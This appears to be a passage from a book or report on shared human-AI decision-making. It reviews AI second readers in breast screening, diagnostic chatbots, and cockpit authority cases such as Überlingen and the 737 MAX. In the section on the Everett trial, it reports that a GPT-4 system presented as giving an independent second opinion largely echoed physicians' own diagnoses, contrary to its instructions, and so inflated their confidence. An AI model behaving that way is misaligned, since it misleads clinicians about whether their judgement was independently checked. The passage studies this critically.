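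An experiment could test whether people who share accountability miss more errors because of the sharing itself or because their duties are unclear. Researchers would tell some participants that they alone answer for a decision and others that they share accountability with a peer, and would give half of each group a written list of the checks they must make. Everyone would review the same AI output with the same planted errors. If the sharing itself is the cause, people who share accountability will miss more errors even with the list. If unclear duties are the cause, the list will remove most of the difference between the groups.

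## Clinical trials and reader studies: the AI system as a second opinion

Double reading in breast screening is the closest thing in medicine to a working peer arrangement, because each reader has a defined task and every disagreement follows a set process. Researchers can replace one reader with an AI system, keep the rest of the procedure the same and see what changes. They can also check the decisions against years of medical records, which is possible in few laboratory experiments.

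### How double reading works

Britain's screening programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. A case goes through these steps:

1. The first reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially qualified radiographer, examines four X-ray images, two of each breast, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.
2. The second reader examines the same images and makes the same decision. In blinded reading, the second reader does not know what the first decided. In unblinded reading, the second reader can see it.
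3. If both readers clear the woman, she waits for her next routine invitation.
4. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers favour recall, while others send those women straight for tests.
5. The arbitrators look at the images, any earlier mammograms and the readers' opinions, and make the final decision.

Two human readers do not always judge independently. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five British services, and in four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision. An AI system that analyses only the images cannot defer to the first reader, so replacing an unblinded second reader with such a system can make the two readings more independent.

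### An AI system in the second reader's place

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compares two versions of double reading on the same women. The 50,000 women came from two London centres, and most of their mammograms dated from 2016. The researchers excluded 4,398 of them, nearly all because the AI system could not process their images, for example if they had breast implants.

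For the human version, the researchers used two readers' original decisions. For the AI version, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with that of a Google AI system. They then applied each centre's arbitration rule, which sent 3,449 cases to arbitration in the human version and 5,283 in the AI version.

Earlier studies had mostly simulated what arbitrators would do. In this study, 22 qualified readers, working in pairs, reviewed all 8,732 cases and agreed on a decision for each. They first looked at each woman's current images and any from her previous screening. They then saw the human readers' notes and, in the AI version, boxes the AI system had drawn around suspicious areas. The system gave no reasons or confidence scores, and only one of the 22 readers had worked with AI before.

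| After arbitration | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI version noninferior if its sensitivity and specificity were less than five percentage points worse. It met this standard easily. The data were consistent with anything from a 0.7-point fall in sensitivity to a 3.2-point rise. Specificity was slightly higher with the AI system, so the result does not depend on the five-point margin, which was generous. A five-point drop in specificity would mean recalling about 50 more healthy women per 1,000, when the human version recalled only 42 women per 1,000 in total.

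The sensitivity below 50% is measured against every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. These include cancers found at the original screening, cancers found at the next routine screening, and interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, usually through symptoms. For cancers found at the original screening, sensitivity was above 92% in both versions.

### Correct warnings that arbitrators dismissed

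An AI reader might be most valuable if it found cancers years earlier than people do, and this one seemed to do so before arbitration. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the share for which the woman was still due for recall afterwards.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two humans: before | Two humans: after | Human and AI: before | Human and AI: after |
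|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Arbitration removed most of the AI version's advantage on the later cancers. The arbitrators kept about two-fifths of the later cancers that a reader had flagged in the human version, but only a quarter in the AI version.

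The arbitrators overruled the AI system's recall for 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next one. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls. The paper's percentages make it possible to estimate how many correct recalls the system made in total, and so to compare the rates at which the arbitrators overruled it:

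| Women whom the AI system recalled | Number | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | About 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | About 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer found | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbitrators almost always upheld the AI system's recalls when the cancer was plain enough for the original readers to have caught it. When the cancer was found only later, they overruled about three in four of the system's recalls, roughly the same rate as for healthy women. For these cancers, dismissing the same share of recalls at random would have worked as well.

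An arbitrator would have had trouble noticing this. Of the 2,400 AI recalls that the arbitrators overruled, 96% were false alarms, because so few of the women had cancer. Even with perfect feedback, an arbitrator would see about 25 correct dismissals for each mistaken one, and might wait up to three years to learn of the mistake.

Some of the dismissals were also reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. Experts later marked the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. The AI system had correctly marked a cancer in 48 of these women, though in 20 of them it had also drawn boxes around areas that weren't important. In the other 36 women, it had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who sees healthy tissue inside the box has good grounds for rejecting the recall, although a recall for the wrong reason might still have led to tests that found the cancer.

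The arbitrators could also check earlier mammograms to see whether a suspicious area had changed since the last screening, while the AI system did not analyse earlier images. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. A mark that has looked the same for three years is usually reassuring, and some of these cancers may have changed too little for anyone to notice.

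Distrust probably contributed too. In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 readers who responded said they "somewhat trusted" the AI system, the second-lowest of five options. Most thought it unreliable in particular situations, such as when it marked too many calcifications (small calcium deposits that are often harmless). The researchers suggest showing a confidence value for each box and telling arbitrators what kind of abnormality the system has detected. The theory of joint judgement gives a reason to expect this to help, since a partner cannot judge the strength of the evidence from a verdict alone.

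These arbitrators kept real as well as formal authority, and they overruled the AI system to spare thousands of women an unnecessary recall. But in this setting, human control also meant that most of the system's early warnings, its most original contribution, went unused.

### The work of settling disagreements

An AI reader reduces work at one stage and adds work at another. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with an AI system for 115,973 women at the five services. Their figures include the scans the AI system could not process, which still needed two human readers.

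| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reads by people | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total time, in screening reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The totals are consistent with counting each arbitration read as five screening reads. For the AI version, that gives 133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration read took about 25 times as long as a screening read.

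An AI reader can save time overall without saving any for the busiest staff. At some services, radiographers do screening reads but not arbitration, so an AI reader could free radiographers while giving radiologists more to do. The amount of extra work also depends on the local arbitration rule. In the London study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that had previously arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall.

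Kelly and colleagues also report that the AI system alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader alone. This comparison excludes second reading and arbitration, so it does not show what a screening service would gain by adopting the system. The AI system also recalled more women, 6.5% against 5.5%.

When an AI system replaced the second reader in a simulation, detection rose by about 18%, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000, at services that arbitrate every proposed recall. In the London study, where people actually arbitrated, the rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8, which could be due to chance. The two studies covered different sets of services, but the contrast is a strong reason to distrust estimates of joint performance that leave out how people respond to an AI system's opinion.

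Kelly and colleagues also ran the system on new mammograms at two services, without letting it affect care. At first it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using scans from 2016, and by 2023 the scans had changed enough to make it far too sensitive. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

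In live use, the extra recalls would have filled the arbitrators' lists with false alarms. An arbitrator who sees one case at a time can reject a bad recall but may not realise that the system's standard has shifted. Someone therefore also has to monitor the AI reader's overall recall rate, which is a separate job from settling individual disputes.

### An AI reader added to the human readers

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a live evaluation in Aberdeen in which the AI system could only reopen cases that people had already decided not to recall. It reopened the cases of 1,345 of the 10,889 women. Senior readers then recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so reopening cases increased the number found by about 10%.

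Finding each additional cancer took about 122 extra reviews and five extra recalls. Most of the reviews were quick, with 848 lasting no more than 30 seconds. Those short reviews led to seven recalls and the detection of three cancers. A short review can be a proper one, since the most common reason for dismissing the AI system's objection was that earlier images showed no notable change. But the researchers will need three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,290 dismissed objections were correct, and the London results suggest that some could be missed warnings.

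Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration before the AI system reopened their cases. The first two readers had disagreed, so arbitrators looked closely at the images and decided against recall. An objection raised after a decision can therefore be useful even when people have already seriously debated the case.

The AI system never received the images of 4,992 women because an old coding error made the clinic's software log staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity. In GEMINI, these women still had two human readers. If the AI system had been the second reader, the service would have needed to notice that it had not read the images and find a person to read them.

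The researchers also simulated a workflow in which a second person would skip cases that both the first reader and the AI system had cleared, while the AI system would still reopen cases it flagged as missed. This would have found the same 11 extra cancers, kept the recall rate about level and cut human reading by up to 31%. However, the simulation assumes that first readers would work just as carefully if they knew that no other person would check the women they cleared. That assumption is doubtful, because people in the circuit-board experiment missed more defects when they believed a robot had already inspected the boards.

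The strongest evidence about patients comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. In the AI group, the AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them.

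| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether screening with AI support would miss more cancers that then appeared between screenings. The rate of these interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper figure is just inside the 20% limit the researchers had set, so they could rule out a rise above that limit but could not show a fall. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists had fewer scans to read.

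MASAI did not test a peer arrangement. The AI system advised radiologists, and they never had to settle a formal disagreement with it. It still had considerable influence over oversight, because it determined which women's scans a second person would see.

In November 2026, England launched a much larger test of an AI second reader, the £10 million EDITH trial, and plans to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, reports that one specialist and an AI system will read most scans. The results should show how arbitrators behave when their decisions affect patients.

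### When the second reader knows who read first

Screening services also have to decide whether to tell a reader that the first reader's opinion came from an AI system. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this with four radiologists, who each reviewed the scans of 220 women after a first reader had marked them. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to reveal the source.

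Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. The paper's summary attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI system, but its results combine AI and human first readers. They show that knowing the source helped, but not that the label "AI" made people more careful.

Another analysis does suggest that the radiologists were especially sceptical of the AI system. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of correcting it were about twice as high if the AI system had made it. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. The same scepticism had a drawback, since the second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI system.

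This is the reverse of automation bias. It also differs from the experiment with managers, in which people at some firms checked a document less carefully when they thought an "AI employee" had written it. One possible reason is that the radiologists had read a one-page summary of the AI system's accuracy and common errors, so they knew what to look for. A label may help more when it comes with information about how the system tends to fail.

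Despite the greater scrutiny, final decisions were less accurate after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI system raised many more false alarms than the radiologists could remove. On its own, the AI system had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with an average of 84.5% for the human first readers.

The setting also differed from ordinary screening. Cancer was present in 85 of the 220 women, whereas screening radiologists normally see it in fewer than one in 100, and the second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. After adjusting for normal cancer rates, the researchers estimated that these readers would recall 208 women per 1,000 after an AI first reading and 168 after a human one, compared with about 40 at the London centres. Readers who expect to find cancer in about a third of women may question a colleague's marks more than they would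 in ordinary screening.

### Diagnosis by conversation

A doctor can also get a second opinion by discussing a case with a language model. In an early trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians who used an ordinary chatbot did not diagnose significantly better than those without it, although the chatbot did well by itself.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the model instructions meant to make it behave more like a colleague. They tested the system, which ran on GPT-4, with 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. Each physician had an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two procedures:

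- **AI second (43 physicians).** The physician answered the case using ordinary references, then gave the case and those answers to the system. The system was supposed to analyse the case independently before comparing its view with the physician's.
- **AI first (27 physicians).** The physician gave the system only the case, read its analysis and then answered.

The system could also produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed or disagreed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. The physician could discuss the case further with the system before submitting the final answer. The two made separate judgements and disagreed openly, as peers do, but the system was an adviser under the four-part test because the physician always made the final decision.

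Graders who did not know where the answers came from marked them out of 19. They gave marks for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A score of 85% therefore means 85% of the available marks and does not mean that 85% of patients received the right diagnosis.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
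| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's summary gives a score of 90% for the AI system alone. This appears to be its median score of 89.5%, rounded, while the physicians' scores are averages. The comparable figure for the system is 87%, which is based on 30 of its answers and does not differ significantly from the physicians' scores with AI. The physicians improved, but the trial gives no evidence of synergy.

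The 75% is the AI-second physicians' own score before they saw the system's answers, not the score of a separate control group. Some of their later improvement could have come from looking at the case again rather than from the AI.

Whether physicians consulted the AI system first or second made little clear difference to the total score. The AI-first group scored three points higher, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (uncertainty range 1% to 16%). When physicians consulted the AI system second, their marks on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the second opinion sometimes made a good answer worse.

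### A second opinion that repeats the first

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the AI system's "independent" analysis was drawing on what the physician had just written. The team then randomly sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the system's diagnoses with the three that physicians had proposed before seeing any AI output.

When the AI system had not seen a physician's answer, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases (one case). When it had seen the answer, its list included all three in 48% (14 cases). For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The system's instructions explicitly told it to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's input, but this did not make its analysis independent.

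A physician who sees the system list the same three diagnoses will take that as confirmation. On these figures, about 13 of the 14 complete agreements would not have happened if the system had worked from the case alone. Yet 97% of physicians in the AI-second group said that seeing the system's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list.

The sample covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers chose to make the comparison after they had seen the transcripts. The system listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two of its own, which may be why physicians in this group improved anyway. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might copy less, but a clinic would have to test this.

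In principle, software can easily prevent this by sending the case to the AI system without the physician's answer, storing the analysis, and revealing it only after the physician has also committed to a view. A second step can then compare the two. GEMINI similarly withheld the AI system's opinion from its human readers until they had finished. The AI-first procedure also fails to produce two separate judgements, because it protects the system from the physician's influence but exposes the physician to the system's.

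### Why different errors help

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with separate diagnoses by five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than single physicians, single models, or groups of only physicians or only models. The researchers attribute this to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

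Suppose, for example, that a physician's list for a breathless patient is pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and pleurisy, in that order, and a model's list is heart failure, pulmonary embolism and anaemia. A first choice scores one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point. Pneumonia and heart failure score one point each, and so does pulmonary embolism, although neither judge ranked it first. If one more judge puts pulmonary embolism anywhere on a list that omits the other two, it wins. Correct diagnoses tend to appear on many lists, while each mistake appears on few as long as the judges make different mistakes.

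If the model had copied the physician's list, pneumonia would have won with two points. The copying that Everett and colleagues found would therefore remove the differences that make a mixed group useful. The Max Planck study combined the answers with a formula, so it does not show that physicians and models would do as well by talking to each other, and it may even be a reason to have them talk less.

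Human and AI mammogram readers also miss partly different cancers. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, a human reader paired with the AI system detected 231 cancers that two human readers missed, and missed 40 that the two human readers detected. In the study with an AI first reader, seven of the eight cancers that the AI system missed were masses. Radiologists more often missed subtle asymmetries between the breasts, and the AI system missed none of these. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a service choosing an AI reader should consider which cancers it misses as well as how many.

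A second opinion with different errors helps only if the final decision takes it into account. The Max Planck researchers' formula gave weight to the models' answers automatically. The London arbitrators had to decide how much weight to give each AI recall, and they rejected most of the early warnings that came only from the AI.

### Who answers for the decision

These studies give good evidence that an AI system can replace a reader in screening without reducing accuracy, provided that people arbitrate and someone controls the system's threshold. The evidence on conversation with a model is weaker. It shows that physicians can benefit from a model's advice on written cases, but there is no sign yet that they improve on what the model can do alone.

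None of the studies recorded who would be accountable for explaining a missed cancer to a patient, or tested whether that accountability changed anyone's decision. The London arbitrators reviewed old cases outside their normal hours, and none of the women's care depended on them, so they could dismiss 2,400 recalls without risking a complaint or a malpractice claim. In a live service, that risk might make them uphold more of the AI system's recalls, which would find some cancers earlier but also send many more healthy women for tests.

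An AI reader also changes the records that people may later have to answer for. If two human readers miss a faint cancer, the file shows two clear readings, but if an AI system marks the cancer and arbitrators dismiss the mark, the file contains a dated image with a box around it. The London study had dozens of such cases. Each dismissal looks damning in hindsight, but a fair review would need to consider the thousands of similar boxes the arbitrators had to judge, most of which did not mark a cancer.

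The reasons for a decision can be harder to record than the decision. Kelly and colleagues found that the national screening software requires a reason for every recall, which their AI system could not supply. If staff have to enter one, they are justifying a judgement that the system made. Arbitration by consensus causes a similar problem, because a joint decision does not show which of the two arbitrators wanted to recall the woman.

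GEMINI came closest to collecting the information needed for accountability. Its staff recorded how long they spent on nearly every case that the AI system flagged for another review, and why they dismissed its flags. As the women return for screening or develop symptoms, the service can compare those reasons with the women's outcomes and learn which kinds of dismissal to stop making.

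## Cockpits: accident investigations and simulator experiments

Two pilots may have less than a minute to settle a disagreement, while a disputed mammogram can wait for a third reader to arbitrate. The aviation industry has therefore had to work out in advance who decides, how a junior pilot should object, and when a machine's instruction should override a person's. The evidence comes mainly from crashes, where recorders preserve what each pilot said and did, and from simulators, where researchers can stage the same emergency for many crews.

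### Two pilots, one commander

Both pilots of an airliner can fly it, and they commonly swap jobs from one flight to the next. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring usually works the radio, reads out checklists and watches for the other pilot's mistakes. The pilot in command, normally the captain, stays in command even when the first officer is flying. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes a definition that requires the pilot in command to be designated before or during the flight.

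US rule 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and gives them final authority over that operation. In an emergency, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as needed to deal with it, but must explain the breach in writing if the regulator asks. The rule therefore gives formal authority and accountability to the same person.

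Two pilots meet every condition of the four-part test for peers except the third, because the captain's view prevails. Many airlines make an exception for landings, where either pilot may call for a go-around (abandoning the approach and climbing away) and the pilot flying must comply. An unnecessary go-around uses only some fuel and a few minutes, so airlines can let the more cautious pilot decide.

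### When a warning does not get through

On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 noticed a problem with the landing gear as they approached Portland, Oregon. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew investigated and prepared the cabin for a rough landing. The flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would leave them very low on fuel, but the captain did not turn for the airport in time. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

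Investigators blamed the captain for failing to respond to the low fuel and to the crew's remarks about it. They also cited the other two crew members, who either did not grasp how serious the shortage was or did not get their concern across. The captain had the formal authority to land at any moment. The engineer had the information that made landing urgent, but stated a fact about the fuel without saying what the captain needed to do.

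Accidents like this led airlines and the US space agency, NASA, to develop crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. It teaches captains to invite objections and junior pilots to make them. One common method, known as PACE, has four steps of increasing force. A first officer in a similar fuel emergency might use them like this:

1. **Probe.** "How much fuel will we have when we land?"
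2. **Alert.** "If we circle for another 15 minutes, we may not reach the runway."
3. **Challenge.** "This plan isn't safe. We need to turn for the airport now."
4. **Emergency.** "Captain, turn now," followed by taking control if the captain does nothing and the danger is immediate.

The steps give a junior pilot a respectful way to begin and a reason to continue if the first attempt fails. They also make it harder for a captain to mistake a serious objection for a passing comment. A person can use the same steps with an AI system, but the last step works only if the person can take control.

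### Counting missed challenges

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how often such objections were missing. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including the Portland crash. Investigators identified 302 crew errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70.

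These failures were rarely minor. In 53 cases, the board had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident, and in another 12 the error had contributed to it.

The study's counts also show which errors crews were most likely to leave unchallenged:

| Type of original error | Errors | Known to be unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision | 51 | 28 | 55% |
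| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure, such as a missed checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| All eight types | 232 | 70 | 30% |

These shares are minimums, because the investigators sometimes lacked evidence about whether anyone had objected, and they counted failure to challenge a group of similar errors as a single failure. Even so, crews clearly challenged departures from a written procedure far more reliably than bad decisions, although a second opinion could help most with decisions.

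The NTSB suggests that first officers find it harder to question a decision because doing so may appear to challenge the captain's authority, whereas pointing out a missed switch is unarguably right. Most of the unchallenged decision errors were also omissions, such as failing to abandon a bad approach. With an omission, there may be no clear moment to speak up, so the first officer waits, hoping the captain will act. The NTSB could not tell from the records how many of the first officers who kept quiet had noticed the error.

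The captain was flying in more than 80% of these accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. The board drew no firm conclusion from the difference, but it cited a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the other pilot was. These findings are an argument for having someone other than the commander do the hands-on work. That could be an AI system, provided the commander stays attentive and keeps up their own skills.

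The 31 accidents do not show that monitoring usually fails, because the study included only accidents in which the board had already faulted the crew. It has no matching count of errors that a second pilot corrected on flights that landed safely. Even if second pilots caught 950 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, investigators would find a monitoring failure in nearly all the crashes that resulted from the other 50.

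The problem has persisted, however. GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed 169 accidents involving major airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not used crew resource management correctly. In a later talk (*Inadequate Monitoring and Cross-checking*), Sumwalt still said that monitoring needed improvement.

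The NTSB recommended more practice in realistic simulators, because better attitudes towards teamwork tend to fade without it. It also favoured having the pilot flying make deliberate mistakes so that the other pilot could practise catching them. An employer could similarly train people who work with AI systems by planting errors in the systems' output.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic alert and then, if the danger grows, an order to climb or descend (a resolution advisory). When both aircraft need an order, their systems coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

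German investigators reconstructed the final minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, which the captain begins about two seconds later |
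| 33 | A copilot points out the order to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot objects again | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

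All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The copilot who objected was right, but was sitting behind the other pilots with no assigned job on that flight. Three seconds after the first objection, the pilot flying pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again.

The repeated instruction seemed to confirm that descending was correct, but it added no independent evidence. The controller did not know about either TCAS order. The controller also told the crew to look for the other aircraft on their right when it was on their left, and the copilot noticed that too.

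The crew had reasons to trust the controller. Controllers' instructions are normally binding, and the Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. But it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The BFU concluded that the rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to keep descending.

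Human oversight on the ground was also weak. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed a visual warning from the controller's screen and cut the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through by phone. The controller with formal authority to keep the aircraft apart therefore lacked information that the TCAS computers and another control centre already had.

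### Why the machine's order prevails

Two months after the collision, ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, issued *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), which urged governments to make sure that crews obeyed TCAS even when a controller told them to do the opposite. Training guidance that ICAO had circulated in 1997 already contained this rule, but national regulations and airline manuals did not apply it consistently.

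The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives the current European wording. Pilots must follow the order immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilots report being clear of the conflict.

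Responsibility changes along with authority. Once a crew leaves its assigned path to obey TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for separating its aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller resumes that duty only after the crew reports returning to its assigned path and they have agreed what the aircraft will do next. This avoids blaming controllers for a manoeuvre they did not order and may not change. ICAO stresses that the pilot in command must still take whatever action will best prevent a collision.

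The rule exists because TCAS has information the controller may lack, including whether it has instructed the other aircraft to climb or descend. It does not depend on TCAS having better judgement than a controller. A crew that does the opposite of what TCAS instructs may fly towards an aircraft that is following its own TCAS instruction, as happened over Überlingen.

Pilots also have little time to debate a TCAS order, which comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. They have about five seconds to react, and Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, calculate that a level aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. That leaves about 7 to 27 seconds. At that rate of descent, each second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet. The controller's first instruction over Überlingen took almost eight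 seconds to say, so a crew that asked for an explanation could use up all the time it had left.

During those seconds, the crew and TCAS are not peers, because TCAS's instructions automatically take priority. Fixing the priority in advance suits this kind of conflict because the question is narrow, TCAS has the relevant data, and a mixture of two reasonable plans can be worse than either. TCAS also follows fixed rules that engineers can test and pilots can learn. A language model that gives advice on a diversion isn't that predictable, and a captain may have several minutes to resolve a disagreement with it. The success of the TCAS rule is therefore little reason to give such a model final authority.

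Pilots do not always follow even this clear rule. In *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar records from nine million flight hours over Europe to examine 1,176 orders. They report that pilots followed only 38% of the orders, and either did not follow the other 58% or flew in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions to orders to climb or descend reached 22%.

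The 38% figure makes pilots look worse than they are, because it appears to come from a check eight seconds after the order, when even a pilot who reacted on time might not quite have reached the required speed. Compliance was markedly better after 12 seconds, though crews still flew almost a third of the orders incorrectly. The aircraft passed each other with more vertical space when pilots complied.

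*TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and IATA, describes a survey of 3,800 pilots in which the share of orders not followed was lower, at 15%. The most common reason was that the crew could see the other aircraft. Seeing a hazard can make people overconfident that they know how to avoid it. The Tupolev's crew had also seen the Boeing, but the BFU found that it was too dark, and the aircraft were approaching too fast, for the crew to avoid it by eye.

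Manufacturers have responded by automating more of the work. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews follow TCAS instructions accurately. This should reduce slow and mistaken responses, but it also gives the automation more authority in practice, since the pilot no longer has to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the power to override

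TCAS announces its order aloud, and the pilots have trained to obey it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a software function called MCAS could push the nose down without any announcement, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s in certain steep or slow manoeuvres. The original version relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

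On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The crew had formal authority over the aircraft but did not know what was pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

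A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but their written report left out this step and some of the warnings they had received. Mechanics and the next crew could have learned from their success what was wrong. A safe landing may be recorded only in a few lines of a maintenance log, without the long investigation that follows a crash.

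The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, knew about MCAS, unlike the Lion Air crew, but lacked the time and means to stop it. Boeing and the US regulator had already told airlines how to respond to an MCAS malfunction. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

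Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time it detects a steep angle, and never to push harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. The US accident board criticised Boeing for assuming in its original safety assessment that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, without testing how they would cope with all the alarms that one bad sensor could set off.

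Aircraft makers disagree about whether pilots should be able to override automatic limits. On most Airbus airliners, computers normally stop the pilot from exceeding a safe angle or bank, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become harder to move near the limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it.

| System | What it does | Can the pilot override it? |
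|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Orders a climb or descent | Physically yes, but the rules forbid flying the opposite way |
| Boeing 777 limits | Resist the pilot's command | Yes, with extra force |
| Airbus limits | Cap the pilot's command | Not with the sidestick in normal operation |
| Original MCAS | Moved the tail by itself | Briefly with the trim switches, or by cutting power to the motor |

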